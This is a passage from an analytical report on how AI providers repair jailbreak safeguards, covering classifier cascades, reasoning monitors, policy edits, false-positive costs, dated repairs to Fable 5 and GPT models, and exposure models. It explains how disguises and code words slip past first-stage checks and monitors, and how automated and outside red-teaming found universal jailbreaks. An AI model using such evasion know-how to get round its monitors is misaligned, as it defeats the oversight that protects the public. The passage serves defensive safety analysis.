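This matters less in a cascade, where the monitor sees only a small part of the traffic. If the first check sends 5.5% of conversations to the monitor, as Anthropic's probe did, and the monitor wrongly blocks one in 20 of those, it wrongly blocks under 0.3% of all traffic. The provider can therefore accept a higher false-positive rate at the monitor, and the disadvantage of reasoning shrinks as the permitted rate rises.

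Rewording the prompt can recover some of the lost recall. Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one set of conversations, this raised recall from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same 1% limit, although the model still did better without reasoning.

### Raising the effort as a repair

When a jailbreak gets past a monitor, engineers can run the monitor on it again several times at a higher effort setting. If the monitor now catches the jailbreak and its variants reliably, they can use the higher setting for similar conversations while they work on a lasting fix. They should rerun the regression set before making that change, because longer reasoning may also make the monitor block harmless conversations that it used to allow.

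If the attack still succeeds, the monitor's reasoning may suggest why. In the bookshop example, if the monitor decodes the message but treats coded answers as allowed, it needs a clearer policy. If it can't decode the message, neither a clearer policy nor more time is likely to help.

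## What do fast fixes cost, and which gaps can they not reach?

Rewording a policy or raising the reasoning effort can't help with a conversation that the cascade's first check never passes to the monitor, so the effect of a fast fix also depends on that check.

### The ceiling set by the first check

A two-stage cascade catches an attack only if the first check passes it on and the monitor then recognises it. Its recall is therefore a product:

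total recall = recall of the first check × recall of the monitor on what it receives

The figures in this table are assumed. In both cases, a policy edit raises the monitor's recall from 80% to 99%. The attacks are familiar in the first case, and in the second a new disguise hides most of them from the first check.

| Attacks | First check passes on | Monitor catches | Total recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
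| Familiar, before the edit | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Familiar, after the edit | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| New disguise, before the edit | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| New disguise, after the edit | 30% | 99% | 30% |

The same edit adds 18 points in one case and about six in the other. Even a perfect monitor couldn't get above 30% against the new disguise.

Providers tune the first check on attacks they already know. For one of Anthropic's earlier cascades, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in the company's own red-teaming data. That is weak evidence that the check would catch a disguise nobody has tried yet. OpenAI's first check has an easier task because it only has to recognise the topic. If an attacker pretends to be a vaccine researcher, the conversation is still plainly about viruses and goes to the monitor. A topic check is weaker against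 code words that make the conversation seem to be about something else.

Some cascades limit the second stage in other ways. In the one Kramár and colleagues tested, the language model judges only cases where the probe's confidence is low, so improving the model's instructions won't help when the probe flags a harmless request with high confidence.

In Anthropic's newest cascade, the probe's score still makes up 55% of the final score after the probe passes an exchange to the larger classifier, whose score makes up the other 45%. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero, and the probe gives a disguised attack −3. If engineers retrain the larger classifier until it gives the attack +3, the final score is 0.55 × (−3) + 0.45 × 3 = −0.3, and the attack still gets through.

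Disguises can also make the model's answers worse, which limits what an attacker gains. Cunningham and colleagues tried two that scatter the request through other text and obscure the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But defenders can't rely on this effect, because the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 appeared to leave its hacking ability intact, according to OpenAI.

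### Which stage missed the attack?

OpenAI publishes the recall of GPT-5.6's whole cascade on a set of deliberately difficult cases:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The cases include borderline conversations from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Recall on more obvious attacks is probably higher.

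Total recall is the product of the two stages' recall, so each stage must have caught at least 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases it received. OpenAI doesn't publish each stage's recall, so outsiders can't tell how much a faster policy edit would help. If the first check passed on 98% of the cases, the monitor caught about 82% of those, and a better policy could recover many of the missed cases. If the first check passed on only 82%, the monitor was already catching about 98% of those, and a better policy would help very little.

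The other rows suggest that screening prompts as well as answers helps much more in biology than in cybersecurity, assuming that all three figures come from the same cases and that "overall" counts a case as caught if either the prompt or the answer gave it away. In biology, screening the answers alone missed 10.3% of cases, and screening the prompts as well cut that to 5.2%. In cybersecurity, it cut the misses only from 20.2% to 19.4%, because the cases that looked harmless in the answer nearly always looked harmless in the prompt too.

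### Computing costs and delay

Written reasoning takes far more computation than a classifier's score. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches, equivalent to adding about 19% to the computation used for everything else. Anthropic estimates that its newest cascade, which has no reasoning monitor, adds roughly 1%.

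OpenAI's figure is a peak. The strict policies it often uses at launch can take a lot of computation to apply carefully. An emergency repair can increase the computation again, especially if staff lower the first check's threshold so that it sends more exchanges to the monitor. If the share it sends rises from 5.5% to 11%, the monitor has to process twice as many exchanges.

How much this matters depends on where the cascade spends its computation. In Anthropic's earlier cascade of two classifiers, the first used about 77% of the total, so doubling the second one's work would have added only about 23%. The newer cascade's first stage is a probe that uses almost no computation, so doubling the second stage's work would nearly double the total, though from a much lower starting point.

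The user may also have to wait. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre processor. With one user, the model wrote a token every 2.15 milliseconds. With sixteen users sharing the processor, each of them waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, but the energy per token fell by about two thirds. The table applies those speeds to the two lengths of reasoning that NVIDIA's researchers compared, one sentence and about 300 tokens:

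| Reasoning before the verdict | One user | Sixteen users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 tokens | 0.03 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 300 tokens | 0.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

These times don't include reading the conversation, and a larger monitor would usually be slower. The provider can shorten the wait by putting fewer users on each processor, but each verdict then costs more. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a chip that they expect to generate tokens about 100 times faster than the B300. They haven't built it yet, and they estimate that better-tuned software on the B300 would roughly halve the new chip's advantage.

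An asynchronous check lets an AI agent continue without waiting, but it can't undo anything that happens before the verdict. Suppose an attacker uses an agent that takes an action every two seconds, and the monitor needs ten seconds to judge each one. The agent completes about five more actions before the monitor can stop it. If one of them sends a stolen file to the attacker, stopping the agent afterwards doesn't get the file back. A better policy makes the monitor more likely to recognise the attack, but the verdict still takes ten seconds.

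Rewording the policy also won't help when an attacker spreads a project over several conversations and the monitor reads each one separately. To help catch this kind of misuse, OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra's monitoring systems more context for accounts it rates as higher risk.

### What harmless users pay

Suppose a provider handles 10 million harmless exchanges a day and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. (Anthropic's newest cascade refused 0.05% of all traffic.) If a hurried fix for a new jailbreak raises the rate to 0.15%, the provider wrongly blocks 15,000 a day, 10,000 more than before.

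If attackers use the jailbreak 100 times that day and the fix stops 90 of those attacks, it blocks about 111 extra harmless exchanges for every attack it stops. That could be well worth it for a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon, but not for one that gets the chatbot to swear.

The average also doesn't show how the extra blocks are spread across users. If 2% of the exchanges are about biology and all the extra blocks fall on them, the fix stops 10,000 of 200,000 biology exchanges, or one in 20. Most users would notice nothing, but a biology teacher preparing a week of lessons could easily run into several blocks.

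OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for its previous models, but it doesn't say how much of that activity was harmless. It acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for users, and lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Some of the lost work is valuable. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that defenders of computer systems need to do, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these exploit tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. The standard safeguards block most of this work deliberately, because an attacker could use the same exploit. These blocks aren't strictly false positives, but unvetted defenders still lose the work. Vetting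 lets a provider keep a strict rule for the public while exempting approved defenders.

### Narrowing Fable 5's biology block

Repairing a safeguard can also mean making it block less. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. People got Fable 5 sooner for other subjects, but those with biology questions mostly had to rely on the less capable model.

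In August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. It still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

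The work took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with both harmless and harmful uses.

A typical round of retraining at Sangfor takes about 16 hours, so training probably didn't cause this delay. Anthropic doesn't break down the time, but telling harmless questions from dangerous ones takes expert judgement, and writing a reasoning monitor's policy would take the same judgement. Blocking a whole subject is much quicker because nobody has to make that distinction. A provider that relies on broad emergency blocks should therefore expect them to affect harmless users for a while.

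### When edits interfere with one another

A policy edit can look sensible when staff write it and still break an earlier edit. In the bookshop's policy, the rule against revealing endings, E1, now overrides every rule about what is safe. The organisers of a book club then complain that the chatbot refuses to discuss how *Quill House* ends, even though they have all finished it.

Staff add a new safe rule: "S4: The customer says they have finished the book. S4 overrides E1." The policy now contradicts itself, because E1 and S4 each override the other. If the monitor follows S4, the crossword attack works again. A customer only has to add "I've read it" to the clue, and the chatbot answers "BAKER".

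The regression set may not reveal this. The stored crossword attack doesn't include the words "I've read it", so the monitor still blocks it and the test passes. Whenever staff add an exception, they should also test versions of the old attacks rewritten to claim that exception. With 60 stored attacks, each exception adds 60 tests.

The number of possible conflicts between rules grows faster than the number of rules. Six rules make 15 pairs, and 20 rules make 190. Most pairs will never conflict, but staff can't always tell in advance which ones will, so they need to run the full regression set even after an edit that only loosens a rule.

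Small increases in false positives add up too. If each fix raises the rate by 0.01 percentage points, anyone is unlikely to object to a single fix, but ten of them raise the rate from 0.05% to 0.15%.

A small regression set won't detect that rise. On the bookshop's 500 harmless questions, the expected number of wrongful blocks would go from 0.25 to 0.75, and even at the higher rate the test would show no wrongful blocks about half the time. With 20,000 questions, the expected number would go from 10 to 30, which staff would probably notice. A provider can also use a shadow deployment, in which the new version classifies real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest cascade this way for a month. A provider can't wait a month during an emergency, but one with millions of exchanges a day could get a useful estimate within hours.

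### Side effects of a different quick fix

Testing a fix on random harmless traffic can also miss the damage, because a fix does the most damage to requests that resemble the attack. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this for activation steering, a different repair that also leaves the model's weights unchanged. Steering changes the model's activations as it runs to push it towards refusing, whereas the activation classifiers in GPT-5.6 only read them.

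Canesse and colleagues collected 400 prompts that had led open models to give harmful answers, 50 for each of eight models. They tested the repairs on four of these models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten similar but harmless prompts, five that kept the form of the original request and five that reused its alarming words.

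The table compares four kinds of steering, with results averaged over the four models. AST steers the model on every prompt, while the other three are designed to limit steering on harmless ones. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
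| No steering | 30% | 98% | – |
| CAST | 73% | 80% | −1.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 90% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 83% | −6.0 |
| AST | 90% | 52% | −16.5 |

AST refused more harmful prompts than any other method, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless neighbours. AlphaSteer had the best balance overall, though not on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B it answered only 74% of the harmless neighbours, and most of those it refused had the same form as the attack.

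A general test can miss an increase in refusals of harmless prompts. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, but the model went from answering 97.1% of harmless prompts that resemble ones it should refuse to answering 70.8%.

These numbers come from small models and a different kind of repair, so they don't predict how many harmless requests a policy edit would block. The same testing method does apply to policy edits, though. The bookshop's regression set already had harmless questions with the same form as the attack, which is how staff caught the problem with banning all puzzles. It should also include harmless questions that use the same words as the attack, such as "Which novels have 'killer' in the title?"

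Canesse and colleagues tested each neighbourhood of similar prompts separately. They warn that many repairs could interfere with one another and gradually increase refusals of harmless requests, but leave measuring this to future work.

### Copies that the provider doesn't control

The fixes described so far work only when the conversation passes through the provider's servers. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The company can retrain its classifier within a day or rewrite its policy within an hour, but neither change affects a copy that somebody else is running. It can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch, and a person who wants harmful help has a reason to keep the old one.

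Other businesses that host the model can protect their own users by adding a monitor or copying the company's new policy. Each has to hear about the jailbreak, install the fix and test it on its own traffic, so some hosts stay exposed longer than others. A copy run privately without a monitor stays exposed indefinitely.

A company may also leave a known gap open in a new release. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a publicly known jailbreak for one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek still worked on the company's next model. They tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add a filter against the jailbreak. It cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded, so most repairs to open models have to happen before release.

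## How quickly have providers closed real gaps?

Sangfor's 16-hour figure comes from one company's small classifier, and OpenAI gave no figure when it said policy edits are faster than retraining. Few repairs to the best-known models are publicly documented, and most of the dates span more than the repair itself. The two fullest accounts are from the summer of 2026. Anthropic retrained a classifier for Claude Fable 5 after Amazon found a way past it. Over roughly the same weeks, OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards, which include a reasoning monitor, while outside testers attacked them. A smaller repair to GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn has the clearest dates.

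### Fable 5 goes offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic examined them and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic therefore didn't count this as a jailbreak.

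A report from Amazon had far greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners. |
| 12 June | The US government, now aware of Amazon's report, orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic shuts them down for everyone. |
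| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic announces a retrained classifier. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreigners. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

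### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

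Part of the dispute is about what the safeguards were supposed to block. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
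| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying past attacks | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The safety margin consists mostly of requests in the third category. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones normally score above 70. If the provider blocks only requests above 70, a disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score from 75 to 65 gets it through. The same disguise fails if the provider blocks everything above 40. It might still get a fairly harmless request through by lowering its score from 45 to 35, which would count as a minor jailbreak.

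Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only this margin. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but they don't settle how dangerous the technique was, because the same prompt might uncover a flaw that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it reports no results on harder flaws.

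The exploit demonstration also doesn't fit neatly into the margin. Anthropic calls the behaviour in the report routine defensive work, but it also lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The classifiers seem to have missed something they were meant to catch, although this miss probably did no harm.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that very rarely the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

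The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so we can't judge how much the fix disrupts harmless work. Anthropic's own list of benign uses includes debugging, so some of the flagged requests are ones it wants to allow.

Anthropic reports that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more often than those for Claude Opus 5. It has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

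The 99% figure applies to one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block that technique. Anthropic gives no figure for variants. If its classifier behaves like Sangfor's, the retraining probably helped against close variants and did little against unrelated attacks, but outsiders can't check this from the published results.

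### What the 18 days measure

The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, so Anthropic took at most that long to retrain the classifier after the order. It could have taken much less time. A 16-hour round like Sangfor's would take up less than 4% of the period. Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready, and during those days it also reviewed Amazon's evidence, tested other models on the same tasks and negotiated with the government. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying officials had worked with the company for weeks to "analyze and approve" the model.

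The general public could have used the jailbreak on Fable 5 for about three days at most, from its release until the shutdown on 12 June, so the 18 days don't measure exposure either. The classifier then allowed Anthropic to restore the service with the gap still closed.

Shutting a model down is the fastest and most complete fix for a jailbreak when the provider runs the model on its own servers. It also blocks every harmless request, so it is hard to justify unless the jailbreak is very dangerous.

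### Automated attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before anyone outside the company could use them. Its automated search used more than 700,000 hours of computation on A100s, an older data-centre processor, or about 80 years on a single A100. Part of the search used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps using outside software. To finish a task, the attacker had to keep getting past the safeguards throughout.

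| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no jailbreak and no blocking | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the repaired safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill. The low scores in the other rows must therefore come from the safeguards.

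Long tasks give the safeguards many chances to catch an attack. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the safeguards have a 1% chance of stopping the attack at each step, and any block ends the task. The attack then gets through all 200 steps about 13% of the time (0.99^200). Since the model could otherwise complete 83% of tasks, the overall success rate would be about 11%, close to the original result. Raising the chance per step to 3% would lower the success rate to about 0.2%.

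Real safeguards don't make independent decisions at each step, so this calculation is only an illustration. But the drop from 10% to 0% may still have needed only a modest improvement in detection. Someone who needs a single short answer would face far fewer checks, so a result on long tasks is weak evidence about that case.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks the 0% is based on. If it ran 300, for example, a true success rate of up to about 1% could still have produced no successes. OpenAI doesn't report how long the repair took or how well variants of this jailbreak worked afterwards.

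### Five weeks of outside testing

Four private firms began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, and OpenAI published the system card 36 days later, on 9 July. The firms looked for universal jailbreaks, which had to produce prohibited output on several examples. OpenAI used this as a first filter before running attacks on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can develop exploits. OpenAI says it had mitigated all the firms' findings before launch.

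OpenAI made repairs in response to the findings from each round of testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, and some worked on long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

OpenAI is more cautious about the outcome of these rounds than about the private firms' testing. It says only that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the institute reported.

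The institute's earlier universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6, but the institute still bypassed the safeguards.

The institute was fast partly because it could see the monitor's policy and reasoning and got live feedback from the classifiers. In the bookshop example, a tester with this access would read "S3 allows help with puzzles" in the monitor's reasoning and know at once which disguise to develop, while an ordinary customer would see only whether the answer arrived. Without this access, the same testers would probably have needed much longer.

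This access makes the rounds a hard test of whether a repair blocks variants, and the institute found another jailbreak after each round of repairs. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new jailbreaks were variants of the ones it had just fixed or used new ideas. It also doesn't say which repairs were policy edits, so we can't attribute the failures to policy editing in particular.

### Rerunning old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra

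A new model can undo earlier repairs, because it may respond differently to an old jailbreak. OpenAI therefore keeps a regression set of jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. For GPT-6 Astra it reran these, tried variations on them and searched for new methods:

| Attacks on GPT-6 Astra | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Known jailbreaks | No material loss of protection. Earlier cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. |
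| Systematic variations on known attacks | No successful exploits on the benchmark |
| Automated searches for new methods | More jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits |

OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks in the last row and is testing them against new and adapted attacks.

Astra has the skill to do much better on this benchmark. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench with the settings for vetted defenders. The safeguards must therefore have stopped the old jailbreaks and their variations from producing exploits.

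The result for variations is more encouraging than anything in the GPT-5.6 tests, but earlier repairs may not be the cause. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the model alone refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refuses more often could block an old attack even if the repair for that attack no longer worked.

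The table also uses different standards of success. Known jailbreaks and their variations counted as successful only if they produced a working exploit, whereas OpenAI reports that the new methods obtained "exploit-development assistance", which could mean much less. Some of the old attacks counted as failures may still get partial help.

Four private firms also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock something the policy forbids without badly weakening the model. OpenAI told these firms which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but it doesn't mention giving them the monitor's reasoning, which the firms testing GPT-5.6 could read, so the Astra testers may have had a harder job. The red-teaming results in Astra's system card also include nothing comparable to the UK institute's rounds on GPT-5.6.

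### A seven-day repair to GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, an outside tester, gives dates for one newer repair in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found the problem before OpenAI released the model in November. One of its tests asks the model to help get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

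SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and reported preliminary findings on 30 October. By 6 November it had an updated version that refused every request in the test, even with the classifiers off. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November.

The repair therefore took no more than seven days from report to delivery. It was less urgent than fixing a live product because the versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout. But if someone had later found a way past the classifiers, the model itself would have refused almost nothing.

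SecureBio doesn't say how OpenAI made the change. The versions it tested shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguards, so the repair might not have involved retraining the main model. We therefore can't count the seven days as evidence for either retraining or policy edits. The 100% refusal rate comes from the same test that exposed the problem, so it doesn't show how the updated version would handle requests in another form.

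### What the dates allow us to compare

These are the repair periods with a known start and end:

| Repair | Period (2026) | Days | What else the period includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5's classifier | 12 to 30 June | 18 | Negotiations and government review |
| GPT-5.6's safeguards | 3 June to 9 July | 36 | Continuous testing and many separate repairs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals | 30 October to 6 November | 7 | Preparation of updated versions for launch |

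OpenAI made many repairs during the 36 days for GPT-5.6, so the figure doesn't mean that it was slower than Anthropic. OpenAI doesn't date the UK institute's rounds. If there were at least three and all took place within those 36 days, they lasted an average of 12 days or less, including the time spent finding the jailbreaks.

None of these cases shows whether a policy edit is faster than retraining. Fable 5's is the only repair whose method we know, and its 18 days mostly reflect a dispute with the government. A useful comparison would need the times at which staff confirmed each jailbreak and started, finished and deployed the fix.

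The evidence on how well the repairs worked is slightly better. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a known attack much less successful. The UK institute's results suggest that a skilled tester with inside information can still use similar attacks after such a repair. Anthropic published no comparable series of attacks on its repaired classifier, so Fable 5's result may look cleaner only because less information is public.

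### Rating severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to resolve partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

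Staff score a jailbreak on capability gain (its advance over existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then add up the scores to get a provisional level. Capability gain gets the top score of 4 if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and misuse would have severe consequences. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

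A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The Log4Shell jailbreak in Anthropic's example would therefore rate CJS-0 today, even if it were public and worked on the first try.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the examples in Amazon's report would probably also score zero for capability gain, because other models could do the same things. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the scale makes the company's main argument decisive. A government more worried about what the technique might find next would reject the zero, and scores on the other factors would not settle the disagreement.

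When jailbreaks are rated by comparison with existing tools, companies whose models share a weakness can each point to the others and give their own jailbreak a low rating. This makes sense for judging one more leak of something already available, but it would be a poor reason for all of them to leave the weakness unrepaired.

Staff can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One possible reason to raise it is that no fix will be available soon, so a jailbreak that a provider can block with a quick policy edit may rank below one that needs months of work.

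### From a rating to a response

The rating is also supposed to decide how quickly the provider acts. Anthropic promises immediate preliminary protections only for jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The promise covers only the start of the response, and it doesn't limit how long it can take to discover and confirm the jailbreak.

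Both companies have set up ways to shorten those earlier stages. Anthropic has its planned 24-hour team and a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It will also share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customer data to be stored for 30 days so that staff can investigate jailbreaks, and it says this requirement does real harm to its dealings with customers.

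OpenAI has a 24-hour rapid-response programme that investigates and addresses new findings, and it is working with other companies on a common rating system. It asks outside testers for a record of each attack so that staff can reproduce it, and it tracks each finding until it is fixed. OpenAI also continues to run automated attacks after launch, so it may find some gaps before anyone reports them.

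Neither company gave a typical response time when it announced its team. Round-the-clock staffing could still save more time than a faster fix. Without such staffing, a report that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday might wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is almost four times as long as one of Sangfor's retraining rounds.

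## Can repair keep pace with attackers?

Round-the-clock staff and quick fixes shorten the time each jailbreak works. Whether repairs keep pace with attackers also depends on how often they find new jailbreaks.

### A model of exposure

Suppose attackers find new jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The provider needs D days to detect each one and R days to fix it, with diagnosis, testing and rollout included in R. Each jailbreak then stays open for D + R days, so the ones open today are those that attackers found in the last D + R days. On average there are λ(D + R) of these. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one is open is:

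1 − e^(−λ(D + R))

The table assumes one new jailbreak every 30 days. All the inputs are assumptions, because providers don't publish their own figures.

| Repair | Detection takes 10 days | Detection takes 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7-day fix | 43% | 23% |
| 1-day fix | 31% | 6% |
| 7-day fix that halves new arrivals | 25% | 12% |
| 1-day fix that halves new arrivals | 17% | 3% |

Cutting the time to fix from seven days to one reduces exposure by a bit over a quarter when detection is slow and by about three quarters when detection is fast.

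The third row represents a slower repair that also blocks variants attackers would otherwise have found next. It beats the one-day fix if it prevents more than 35% of new jailbreaks when detection takes 10 days, or more than 75% when detection takes one day. A provider that edits a policy on the first day and retrains a classifier the following week might get close to the last row. Retraining gave the best measured protection against close variants, but nobody seems to have measured how much any repair slows the discovery of new jailbreaks.

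The formula still works when detection times vary, if D is their average, but a few slow cases can then matter more than all the others. Suppose the provider detects nine out of ten jailbreaks in a day and the tenth after 200 days, for an average of 20.9 days. With a one-day fix, the chance that at least one jailbreak is open is 52%, and an instant fix would lower it only to 50%.

The model gives equal weight to a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear and one that helps someone build a weapon, and to a jailbreak that one person knows and one that thousands have read about. It assumes that every fix works. It also leaves out attackers who find a jailbreak and save it until they need it, which gives a provider that watches for misuse nothing to detect in the meantime. Finally, it treats discoveries as independent, but one published jailbreak can inspire many variants. Such clustering would produce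 more days with no open jailbreak than the formula predicts, and also more days with several.

### How much harm fits into the window?

A jailbreak that stays open for 11 days is of limited use to someone whose project takes three months. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to quantify this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for a hypothetical AI company that worries about novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

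Experts first write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. Paid testers then try to get answers to these requests despite the safeguards, and the company records how long each tester takes to get each answer. It adds time for account bans, which it measures in a separate test.

Next, the company works out what this delay does to an attacker's chances. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day, and E(r) the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same point, and so the same probability of success, p:

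p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the project takes 60. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all 60 answers by 90%, even though it is still possible to get every answer.

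The company estimates the harm by multiplying the expected number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and by the damage from a successful attempt. It then subtracts the harm it would expect if it had never released the model.

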